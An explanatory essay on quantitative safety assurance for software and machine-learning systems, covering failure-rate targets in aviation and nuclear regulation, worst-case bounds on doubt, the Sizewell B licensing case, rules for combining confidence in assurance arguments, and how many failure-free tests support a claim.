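# Bounded uncertainty and the limits of assurance for learned models

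## What does it mean to assure a system?

Assurance is the work of justifying a claim that a system's failures will stay within a stated bound. Engineers do this for systems whose failures can kill people, such as airliner flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and railway signalling, and a regulator often has to accept the justification before anyone may use the system. Engineers developed these methods for systems that people had designed part by part. They now also want to use programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, and the established methods fit those programs badly.

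Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways. "Very rarely" has to be given as a number, such as once in a million demands.

A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. *Evidence* is an observation, measurement or experiment that bears on a claim, and the *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through smaller claims, to one top claim. Together they make up an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if the top claim concerns safety. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, the top claim might be that it fails fewer than one in a thousand times it is needed. This would rest on smaller claims that the designers have found every condition requiring a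 shutdown, that the software responds correctly to each, and that the sensors work. Test records, reviews and repair histories would be the evidence for those claims. A sceptic can then trace the argument down to the step she doubts.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) quotes the international standard definition of a claim, which includes a limit on the value of some property, such as a failure rate, and a limit on the uncertainty about whether the value falls within that range. By that definition, "it fails less than once in a thousand demands" is an incomplete claim because it sets no limit on the uncertainty.

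Assuring a system takes more than a good test score. If a program gets 99.9 percent of a test set right, we know how it did on those cases. Whether it will err less than once in a thousand times next year depends on how the testers chose the cases, how many they used, and whether next year's cases resemble them. Assurance requires an argument for each of these points. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent gains in AI reliability but do not call them assurance, because the gains come without a justified bound on failures.

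Assurance also differs from a guarantee, meaning a statement proved to hold under listed assumptions. An assurance case has to cover the assumptions as well, so some doubt always remains. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, makes the same distinction and also separates assurance from insurance, which pays out after the harm. A promise isn't assurance either, because a company that promises to build safely has made a commitment about its own conduct but has not yet given anyone a reason to believe that the system is safe.

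### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose careful measurement has shown that one coin is fair. A second coin came from a box of trick coins and nobody knows its bias, so it might land heads almost always, almost never, or anything in between. A sensible bettor would give heads a probability of one half on the next toss of either coin.

The two halves have different sources, though. With the fair coin, the uncertainty is chance in the world, and studying the coin further won't reduce it. Statisticians call this *aleatory* uncertainty. With the trick coin, we are also ignorant about the coin itself. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and a few tosses will reduce it.

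A run of tosses brings out the difference. The fair coin gives ten heads in a row with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. If every bias $p$ of the trick coin is equally likely beforehand, the same run has probability

$$\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp = \frac{1}{11},$$

which is about 93 times as high. After those ten heads the bettor should put 11/12 on heads for the trick coin, and still one half for the fair one. Now read "failure" for "heads". Two systems can look equally risky on a single use and differ enormously in their chance of failing again and again, because a bad bias affects every toss. A design fault in software is like that, since every copy of the program carries it.

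For a real system, the aleatory part is mostly a matter of which inputs happen to arrive. The epistemic part is the assessor's ignorance of the true failure rate. An assessor's *confidence* in a claim is the probability she gives to its being true, and her *doubt* is one minus that. (How much doubt a claim can bear depends on how small a failure rate it states.)

The trick coin is also an easy example, because everyone knows that it has two sides and that one toss does not influence the next. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adapts a four-level scale on which the coins occupy only the lower two levels. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete. At the fourth, nobody can assume they know how the thing under study is structured, and qualitative judgement replaces reliable numbers. A camera system that recognises pedestrians in city traffic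 can raise doubts at all four levels.

### Target failure rates and where they come from

The best way to express a failure rate depends on what the system does. Failures per hour make sense for a system in continuous control, such as an autopilot. A protection system is idle until something else goes wrong. For such systems, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen occasion of use. The paper's example is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

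"Randomly chosen" needs a distribution to choose from. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in real use. If it gives input $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, and $F$ is the set of inputs on which the program fails, then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x).$$

So a pfd describes a program in a particular setting. If a program fails on just one kind of input, its pfd is $10^{-4}$ at a site where that kind makes up one input in 10,000. The same program has a pfd of $10^{-2}$ at a site where it makes up one in 100. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others.

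Aviation has the best-known targets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these figures for large airliners:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | $10^{-3}$ or less |
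| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ or less |

The bottom row, one in a billion, has two derivations. The first starts from the rule itself, under which a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights of about 90 minutes each. The larger figure comes to 1.5 billion hours, so the rate has to be somewhere around $10^{-9}$ per hour. (This is good to an order of magnitude and no better. The FAA is willing to treat a factor of three as close enough.)

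The second derivation is historical. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that system design caused a tenth of them. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all systems together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed, without having measured it, that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$. The FAA has kept the figures because the safety record of aircraft certified under them has stayed acceptable.

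Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from one critical system among many. They also note that the aviation figure excludes software faults, which certifiers control through the rigour of development. Even for hardware, the FAA does not accept the number alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and a calculated $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

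The target for cars is less settled. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept self-driving cars even if they caused only one death per billion miles. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, though that is a tenth of the present toll. They think self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

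Protection systems can have much weaker targets, because a failure does harm only if it coincides with a demand. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, a system with a pfd of $10^{-3}$ will miss one about every 10,000 years. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives $10^{-3}$ as typical of early nuclear protection. Regulators today are wary of going far beyond that where software is involved. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives $10^{-4}$ as the best figure anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. ONR also asks for a robust justification for anything better than about three failures in ten demands, and for 95 to 99 percent confidence in such figures. Finnish rules, as reported by STUK, the country's nuclear safety authority, set a limit of $10^{-5}$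 per demand for failure of the reactor's emergency shutdown, "with a good confidence". Both regulators ask for a rate and a confidence together, in line with the standard definition of a claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort these levels into weak assurance ($10^{-3}$), modest ($10^{-6}$) and strong ($10^{-9}$), and suggest $10^{-12}$ for risks to human existence. They call the allocation speculative, since the right number depends on how many systems are in use and what harm each can do.

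### How engineers assure conventional software

Testing alone cannot feasibly establish a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$, so engineers also examine the design. They aim for justified confidence that the system contains few or no faults, and infer that failures will be rare.

The process starts with *hazard analysis*, a search for circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. One common method is to go through each output of the system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. The designers then change the system to remove each hazard or limit its effects, which can create new hazards. For example, if they cannot remove every source of fire, they may add a system to put fires out, and then have to consider what happens when that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that hazard analysis is not an exact science and depends on skill and experience.

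Engineers derive *requirements* from this, which describe what the system must achieve in the world but not how. For the reactor, a requirement might be that the chain reaction stops before the pressure reaches a dangerous level. The *specification* then defines the behaviour that will achieve this, for example that the control rods drop within half a second once two of three pressure sensors read above a set value. Engineers also write down their assumptions about the surroundings, such as how fast pressure can rise and how sensors break. Someone must confirm that the requirements capture what people need and that the assumptions are true, which is called *validation*. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the assumptions are often the most fault-prone part of the whole process.

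Three checks remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. The names come from an FAA-sponsored group that tried to reduce the many aviation standards to a few underlying properties. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains them as checking that engineers have specified the product properly, that it does everything they specified, and that it does nothing it shouldn't.

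- **Intent.** The specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. A reviewer might notice here that the two-of-three rule does nothing if two sensors stick at a low reading.
- **Correctness.** The implementation does what the specification lays down, under all the operating conditions that engineers can foresee. Tests, code review and sometimes mathematical proof supply the evidence.
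- **Innocuity.** Any part of the implementation that the specification did not call for has no unacceptable effect. Programmers who need two trigonometric functions usually install a whole mathematical library, and someone must show that the rest of it is harmless.

All three depend on people being able to trace a need to a requirement, then to the specification, and then to particular lines of code. Standards deliberately make this laborious. For the most critical aircraft software, Rushby counts 71 objectives that a developer must meet, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them.

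### Programs that come from training

A neural network is a program made up of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last produces the answer. People choose the number of layers and the form of the arithmetic, but not the weights. With different weights, the same network might recognise cats or read handwriting.

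Training sets a neural network's weights, which start out random. A training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and uses calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it. The program shifts each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times. The first stage of training a large language model works the same way, with the next word of a text as the known answer.

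Nobody writes down the network's reasons because no step in this procedure requires it. An engineer can print every weight and still be unable to identify the ones that handle a stuck sensor or explain their values. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* observes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. With a learned network, according to the roadmap, the links from higher to lower requirements "are broken" because the lowest level of requirement is the trained network itself. The roadmap covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training. The FAA considers systems that keep learning in service a harder problem, still at the research stage.

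People often train a network because they cannot write a specification. No one has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of dots of light, for example. The training examples serve as the specification instead, but according to Dstl they express the requirements only partially. Daw and Holloway mention a case in which assessors applied the three checks to a small neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. The assessors could establish innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not fully represent real conditions.

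Aviation has no settled procedure for such components yet. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, was still developing its process standard for certifying aeronautical products that use AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The FAA expects its existing safety regulations to remain adequate for learned systems, but it sees a gap in the methods for showing that a system meets them. Which of those methods, from hazard analysis to the three checks, still work when the program was produced by training?

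## Why must the doubt behind a safety claim be bounded?

An assessor believes a safety claim only to some degree, whether a person designed the program or a training procedure fitted it to data. The British nuclear regulator's best figure for software is a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$, held with 95 to 99 percent confidence, which leaves a doubt of 1 to 5 percent. A 5 percent doubt is 500 times as large as the failure probability in the claim, and whoever decides to switch the system on has to take account of both.

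Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how. Their argument has four premises:

1. The decision depends on the chance that the system will fail the next time someone needs it.
2. The assessor doesn't know the true pfd. The chance of failure therefore has to cover every value that the pfd might have, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, and this includes the values that would make her claim false.
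3. The claim sets no limit on how bad the system is if the claim is false.
4. Unless she knows something more, she must allow for a system that fails every time.

So the doubt has to be as small as the failure rate she wants to rely on, or something besides the claim has to limit how bad the system can be.

### The worst case

Let $f(p)$ describe the assessor's belief about the pfd, so that it is high for values of $p$ that she finds plausible and low for the others. Her chance of failure on the next demand is the average over all of them:

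$$P(\text{failure}) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p)\, dp.$$

Hardly anyone could draw the whole curve. Suppose that she will commit herself to one point on it, and says that she is $1-x$ confident that the pfd is at most $y$. Many curves agree with that statement. To find the most pessimistic, we move all the probability as far towards failure as the statement allows. The portion $1-x$, which she has spread over values up to $y$, goes to $y$ itself. The remaining $x$ goes to 1, which stands for a system that fails on every demand. The average then gives an upper limit:

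$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

The right-hand side also equals $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. In the worst case, a demand goes well only if the claim is true, which has probability $1-x$, and the system then copes with this particular demand, which has probability $1-y$. The expression is symmetric in $x$ and $y$, so a doubt of one in 1,000 has the same effect on this worst-case failure probability as a failure rate of one in 1,000. The failure probability is also at least $x$ however small $y$ is, so a stronger claim can't make up for a large doubt.

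Suppose that the designers of a power plant want to enter a pfd of $10^{-3}$ for the shutdown system into a larger calculation, and to treat it there as certain. The assessor can support this with a stronger claim held at less than full confidence. Setting $x + y - xy = 10^{-3}$ gives the confidence that she needs:

| Claim about the pfd | Largest permitted doubt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
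| At most 5 in 10,000 | 0.050% | 99.95% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.090% | 99.91% |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 0.099% | 99.901% |
| Zero (the system never fails) | 0.100% | 99.9% |

Strengthening the claim from one in 10,000 to perfection raises the permitted doubt by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked whether a stronger claim could justify a kind of reasoning they had seen in real safety cases. In their example, an expert is 99 percent confident that the pfd is below $10^{-5}$ and concludes that she may as well be certain it is below $10^{-3}$. Although her claim is a hundred times stronger than it needs to be, her 1 percent doubt puts the bound at about one in 100, ten times too high.

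This approach soon becomes hopeless for stricter targets. For a pfd of $10^{-5}$, the assessor would need more than 99.999 percent confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or be believed if they did. For aviation's target of $10^{-9}$, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call the corresponding figure "completely implausible" in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*.

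The bound applies to one demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against extending it to many. Suppose an assessor is 99.91 percent confident that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most $10^{-4}$, which gives a bound of $10^{-3}$. If she treats that bound as an ordinary failure rate, she calculates the chance of surviving 1,000 demands as $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 percent. The true worst case is $(1-x)(1-y)^{1000}$, or 90 percent, where $x$ is her doubt of 0.0009 and $y$ is the claimed limit of $10^{-4}$. The two results differ because, as with the trick coin, a false claim would affect all 1,000 demands together, so most of the risk comes from one unlikely possibility and does not accumulate with each use.

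### Limiting how wrong the claim can be

The step from "the claim is false" to "the system always fails" does most of the damage in these examples. A shutdown system that misses its target of one in 10,000 might fail one time in 5,000, or one in 50. Few engineers would expect it to fail every time. If the assessor can defend a cap $c$ on the pfd that holds even when her claim is false, the $x$ goes to $c$ instead of 1:

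$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-x)\,y + x\,c.$$

With the British regulator's figures of $y = 0.0001$ and a doubt of 5 percent, the bound without a cap is about 0.05. If the assessor can show that the pfd is at worst 0.01, which is 100 times what she claimed, the bound becomes $0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01$, or about 0.0006. This is more than 80 times smaller, with the same claim and the same doubt. The same cap would let her support the plant designers' $10^{-3}$ with 91 percent confidence in $10^{-4}$, instead of the 99.91 percent she needed without it.

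Bloomfield and colleagues mention a cap of 100 only in passing, and they warn that such models are "harder to defend". The difficulty is that any doubt about the cap is added in full to the bound. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the cap is wrong, and the system might then always fail, the bound goes back up from 0.0006 to about 0.0016. So the assessor still has to be nearly certain, but only of the much weaker claim that the system fails no more than one time in 100. Establishing that takes far less evidence than establishing one in 10,000, and she may remain quite unsure where the pfd lies below the cap. An assurance case can therefore need "minimal" uncertainty without needing complete certainty.

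Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same arithmetic to the claim that a system has no dangerous faults at all. Here $y$ is zero, and the chance of failure is the doubt multiplied by the chance that the system fails if it is faulty. Early nuclear regulators, as they tell it, in effect gave no credit for confidence in the design and asked for tests to show a pfd below $10^{-3}$. Had they accepted 90 percent confidence that the software was free of faults, much cheaper tests showing a pfd below $10^{-2}$ would have led to the same result. (They admit to cutting corners in this calculation.)

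A cap can also limit harm instead of failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a general formula, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok}.$$

$P_{ok}$ is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ is the risk if the argument is correct, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk if it isn't. An engineer can work on any of the three. More evidence raises $P_{ok}$. A separate device that steps in when the system fails lowers $R_{\neg ok}$. This can work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the system, as long as the same flaw does not also disable the device.

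### A smoother spread of belief

Assessors seldom believe anything as extreme as the worst case, so Bloomfield and colleagues also tried a more natural curve, the log-normal distribution, which reactor safety studies often use. It is a bell curve when drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the pfd by ten. On an ordinary scale it is lopsided, because a pfd cannot fall below zero but can lie far above the assessor's best guess.

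Because of that long upper tail, the average exceeds the most likely value. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the bell curve for the natural logarithm of the pfd, the most likely value is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ and the average is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{average}}{\text{most likely}} \approx 0.65\,\sigma^2.$$

A width of 1.2 makes the average about ten times the most likely value, and a width of 1.7 makes it nearly 100 times. The chance of failure on the next demand equals the average, so two assessors who agree on the most likely value can face very different risks if one is less sure.

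The paper's worked example uses *safety integrity levels* (SILs), the bands into which the international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety equipment. SIL 2 covers pfds from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, and SIL 1, the next band down, covers $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$. Every assessor in the example thinks the most likely value is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2. For an assessor who is fairly sure of this, the average pfd is 0.004. For another, who is only 67 percent confident that the system belongs in SIL 2 or better, the average is 0.01, on the border of SIL 1, and any less confidence would move it into SIL 1. The standard requires at least 70 percent confidence in some kinds of hardware data, which by this calculation is barely enough to keep the average in SIL 2.

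For 67 percent confidence in a pfd of 0.01, the worst-case bound $x + y - xy$ is 0.34, whereas the log-normal curve gives 0.01. The difference comes from the curve's tail, which leaves only a 0.1 percent chance that the system fails more than one time in ten. Choosing this curve therefore in effect caps the pfd, and an assessor who uses it needs some reason to believe that the tail really is so thin.

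Bloomfield and colleagues tested whether experts' beliefs look like this by asking 12 people from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems, to judge a safety function's probability of failure on demand. The experts gave a first judgement after a 20-minute presentation, a second after individually requesting more information, a third after seeing what everyone else had received, and a last after discussing it together. Three of them remained doubters and gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, but their average was 0.01, on the border of SIL 2. Because the study covered only 12 people and one system, the researchers took the result as little more than support for a lopsided curve. The study shows how these experts spread their doubt, but it can't show whether they were right, because nobody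 knew the system's real failure rate.

The researchers think that assessors already allow for this by rule of thumb. When the evidence points to SIL 2 but leaves much uncertainty, an assessor will accept the system only as SIL 1. For arguments that rest mainly on following a prescribed process, the researchers suggest reducing the claimed SIL by at least two levels.

### Sizewell B

British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, depended on software, and the plant's safety case required a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no higher than $10^{-4}$. The evidence included the quality of the development process, tests, and analysis of the program's code, but according to Bishop and colleagues, experts from the nuclear industry could not agree that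 it supported this figure with enough confidence.

The reactor also had a simpler secondary protection system built from hardware, which covered a narrower range of functions. The engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that $10^{-3}$ was enough for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The regulators accepted this figure, which was ten times less strict than the original target. Only after the reactor was licensed did engineers run the software through extensive tests representative of real operation, and these supported $10^{-3}$ with high confidence.

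The calculation worked, but Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that the experts were reasonably confident of $10^{-4}$, so $10^{-3}$ was cautious enough to treat as true. By the worst-case bound, this holds only if "reasonably confident" meant 99.91 percent. Much lower confidence could have been enough with a defensible cap, but nobody had stated one.

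After the licensing, an official advisory committee set up a Study Group on the Safety of Operational Computer Systems, whose final report was *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998). British safety law already expected risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Members of the group discussed a companion principle, that an assessor should be *as confident as reasonably practicable* that a system has reached the required level. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as one of the group's recommendations. Bishop and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say that it came up in discussion and that in the published text the group asked more generally for official guidance to recognise the importance of confidence. Regulators had not adopted the principle by 2011, but the nuclear safety principles they reissued in 2006 call for "confidence-building", in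 which a team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software and others assess the test programme independently.

The principle explains why extra checks are useful even when they find no faults. A month of such checks leaves the software and its true pfd unchanged, but it reduces the assessor's doubt, and with it the chance of failure she must base her decision on.

### How doubts combine

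Up to now $x$ has been a single number. In an assurance case it has to come from all the claims underneath the top one. The case for the reactor shutdown system, for instance, rested on three, about the shutdown conditions, the software and the sensors. If the argument is valid, the top claim can be false only when at least one of the three is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

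$$\text{doubt(top)} \le \text{doubt}_1 + \text{doubt}_2 + \dots + \text{doubt}_n.$$

By the *sum of doubts*, 1 percent doubt in each of the three claims means at most 3 percent doubt in the top claim, however the claims depend on each other. If they are independent, the assessor can instead use the *product rule* and multiply the confidences, which gives $0.99^3 = 0.970$, a doubt of 2.97 percent. The two rules nearly agree when the doubts are small.

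Real cases have many more than three claims. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument in which every claim rests on four others, and the assessor has 99 percent confidence in each item at the bottom. Under the product rule, confidence falls to 96 percent at the first level up, about 85 percent at the second, about 52 percent at the third, and below 8 percent at the fourth, which rests on 256 items. Adding the doubts instead gives zero confidence at the fourth level. To keep the total doubt to the 0.09 percent in the earlier example, an assessor with 20 claims would need 99.9955 percent confidence in each.

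These figures are clearly too gloomy for some arguments, because engineers often add a claim to strengthen the case for something and not because it is one more thing that could go wrong. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They choose a rule according to why the claims are there. The table shows their results for three claims held with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

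| How the three claims support the one above | Rule | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may depend on each other in any way | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using each claim's confidence given the earlier ones (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each deals with its own equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 0.85 |
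| They all deal with the same concerns | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each deals with the concerns by an independent route | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

With the same three inputs, the doubt ranges from 0.3 to 45 percent. Most of that range depends on how the assessor judges the claims to be related, especially whether they are independent.

The last row is the most tempting because it is the only one in which evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests give her 95 percent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives her 90 percent. If the two methods' errors are independent, she can multiply the doubts. 5 percent of 10 percent is 0.5 percent, so she is 99.5 percent confident. But suppose she is only 90 percent sure that they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply 99.5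 by 90 percent to get about 89.5 percent, and conclude that diverse evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt. This is lower than the 95 percent she had from the tests alone, which can't be right as a measure of what she knows. Their calculation gives her zero confidence if independence fails, but by their own rule for fully overlapping evidence, she should still have 95 percent.

They also say that the absolute numbers from their earlier method have little significance and that assessors should use them to compare arguments. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a safety case for an advanced AI model and repeat that caution in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The caution is awkward for the worst-case bound, which needs an absolute value for $x$.

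### Objections

Bishop and colleagues, who helped develop the bound, call it "too conservative to have practical usefulness" when it rests on an expert's prior beliefs alone. Giving the expert credit for believing that the system may be perfect barely lowers it. With 99 percent confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, the bound is 0.0105. If the expert is also 90 percent sure that the system has no faults, it falls only to 0.0100. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 1 percent doubt, which is assigned to a system that always fails, so lowering it much requires evidence against such a system. Even a short run of failure-free operation lowers it a great deal, because a system that always fails would have failed. The bound's pessimism is a good reason to go beyond it but doesn't refute it, because no lower bound follows from one claim and one confidence level. Anyone who finds it too pessimistic must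 believe something further about how bad the system could be, and can be asked to defend that belief.

The objection that experts can't supply these numbers is harder to answer. Bishop and colleagues concede that it is hard to get even one or two reliable pairs of claim and confidence from an expert, and that people are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. The bound requires such a judgement, because a doubt of one in 100 is very different from a doubt of one in 10,000. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) adds that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. A figure of 95 percent might come from thousands of measurements or from a hunch, and after a few steps of calculation nobody can tell which.

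Their alternative uses no probabilities. An assessor marks a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports the verdict, and otherwise marks it uncertain. They tried this on an argument about a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool did about as well as human experts on a set of test images, but the experts might have found more cracks by inspecting the structure in person. That one open question made the top claim uncertain. The method shows where more work is needed and stops assessors from hiding a serious gap in an average. However, two claims marked "true" may carry very different amounts of doubt, and the method cannot show whether a doubt is small enough for a target of $10^{-4}$. They say they have not yet tested it on real cases.

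Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep the numbers but record ignorance separately. They divide each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With $r$ pieces of evidence for a claim, $s$ against it, and the usual starting weight of 2, the three parts are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

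An assessor with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. After 49 observations each way, her belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and her uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would be one half in both cases, as it was for the trick coin and the fair one. The separate uncertainty value shows where more evidence would help. To decide about the next use, though, she still has to turn the three numbers back into one probability, which is again one half.

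The most thorough criticism came from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Most of the inventors had offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. One pair had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another team had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples and found a variant with an implausible result for nine of the 12 methods. For two of the others, they had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not lend itself to variation.

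Several of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples involve averages. If a case covers 20 hazards and the evidence is excellent for 19 and terrible for one, the average is still high, even though the neglected hazard may kill someone. The average also depends on how people divide up a claim. Two claims with confidence 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but if someone splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims at 95 percent each, the average rises to 90.9 percent. In another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. They concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

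Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the problems in these examples because they calculate confidence only after a separate check. Reviewers first have to agree that every claim in the argument is true and that each step follows, so a hazard with terrible evidence would stop the case before anyone computed an average. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the split into ten claims contrived, because dividing one test campaign into ten gives ten weaker pieces of evidence and the confidence in each part ought to drop. They also multiply by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. When that confidence is 0.01 percent, they get a confidence in safety of 0.009 percent, as one would expect.

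The reply about the hazard list is convincing. The one about weak claims works for the extreme case but less well for moderate ones. Suppose that reviewers accept all 20 claims as true, with 99.9 percent confidence in 19 of them and 90 percent in the last. The average is 99.4 percent, so the weak claim barely affects it, whereas adding up the doubts gives a total of 11.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby do suggest keeping the older rules as a supplementary warning for such cases. But they have not supplied the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, from experiments or past projects, that assessors who use a method reach better decisions. They also acknowledge that few practitioners are enthusiastic about quantitative methods. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, cite earlier findings that the extra work puts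 practitioners off, and they have built a model to estimate how that work grows with the size of the argument.

Estimates of risk have misled people both with and without numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on risk calculations and discounted engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. They also mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials interpreted "fair chance" differently.

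The critics have shown that nobody should trust a confidence of 99.91 percent merely because a calculation produced it. But the assessor still needs a limit on doubt, because the bound holds however she arrives at $x$. A ceiling she can defend, such as "no more than 5 percent", is enough without a precise value if she can also defend a cap on how badly the system might perform. If she can defend neither, her claim is consistent with any chance of failure on the next demand, up to 1.

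## How much can testing establish on its own?

A single test is enough to expose a system that fails every time, and the possibility of such a system accounted for most of the worst-case bound. Testing is therefore a natural way to cap the pfd. It also doesn't require knowing how a program works, so an assessor can test a neural network as readily as any other program. But she may need a very large number of tests, and she can rely on the results only if several assumptions about the tests hold.

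### Counting passes

Suppose a system has a true pfd of $p$ and its demands are independent. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the pfd were one in 1,000 or worse, the chance of $n$ straight passes would be at most $0.999^n$, which drops below 1 percent at $n = 4{,}603$. An assessor who sees 4,603 passes and no failures can therefore claim with 99 percent confidence that the pfd is below one in 1,000, meaning that either the claim is true or something with less than a 1 percent chance has happened.

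The bound on doubt instead requires the probability that she herself gives to the claim. To get it, she needs a starting belief, which she updates by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. If she starts by treating every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as with the trick coin, she reaches 99 percent after 4,602 passes, the figure Bishop and colleagues give. The probability she gives to a failure on the next demand is then $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.0002.

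Showing that the probability of failure per test is at most $p$, for small $p$, takes about $4.6/p$ failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence and $3/p$ for 95 percent. The British nuclear regulator's limit of $10^{-4}$ therefore takes about 46,000 failure-free tests at the higher confidence. Engineers can run that many simulated reactor emergencies.

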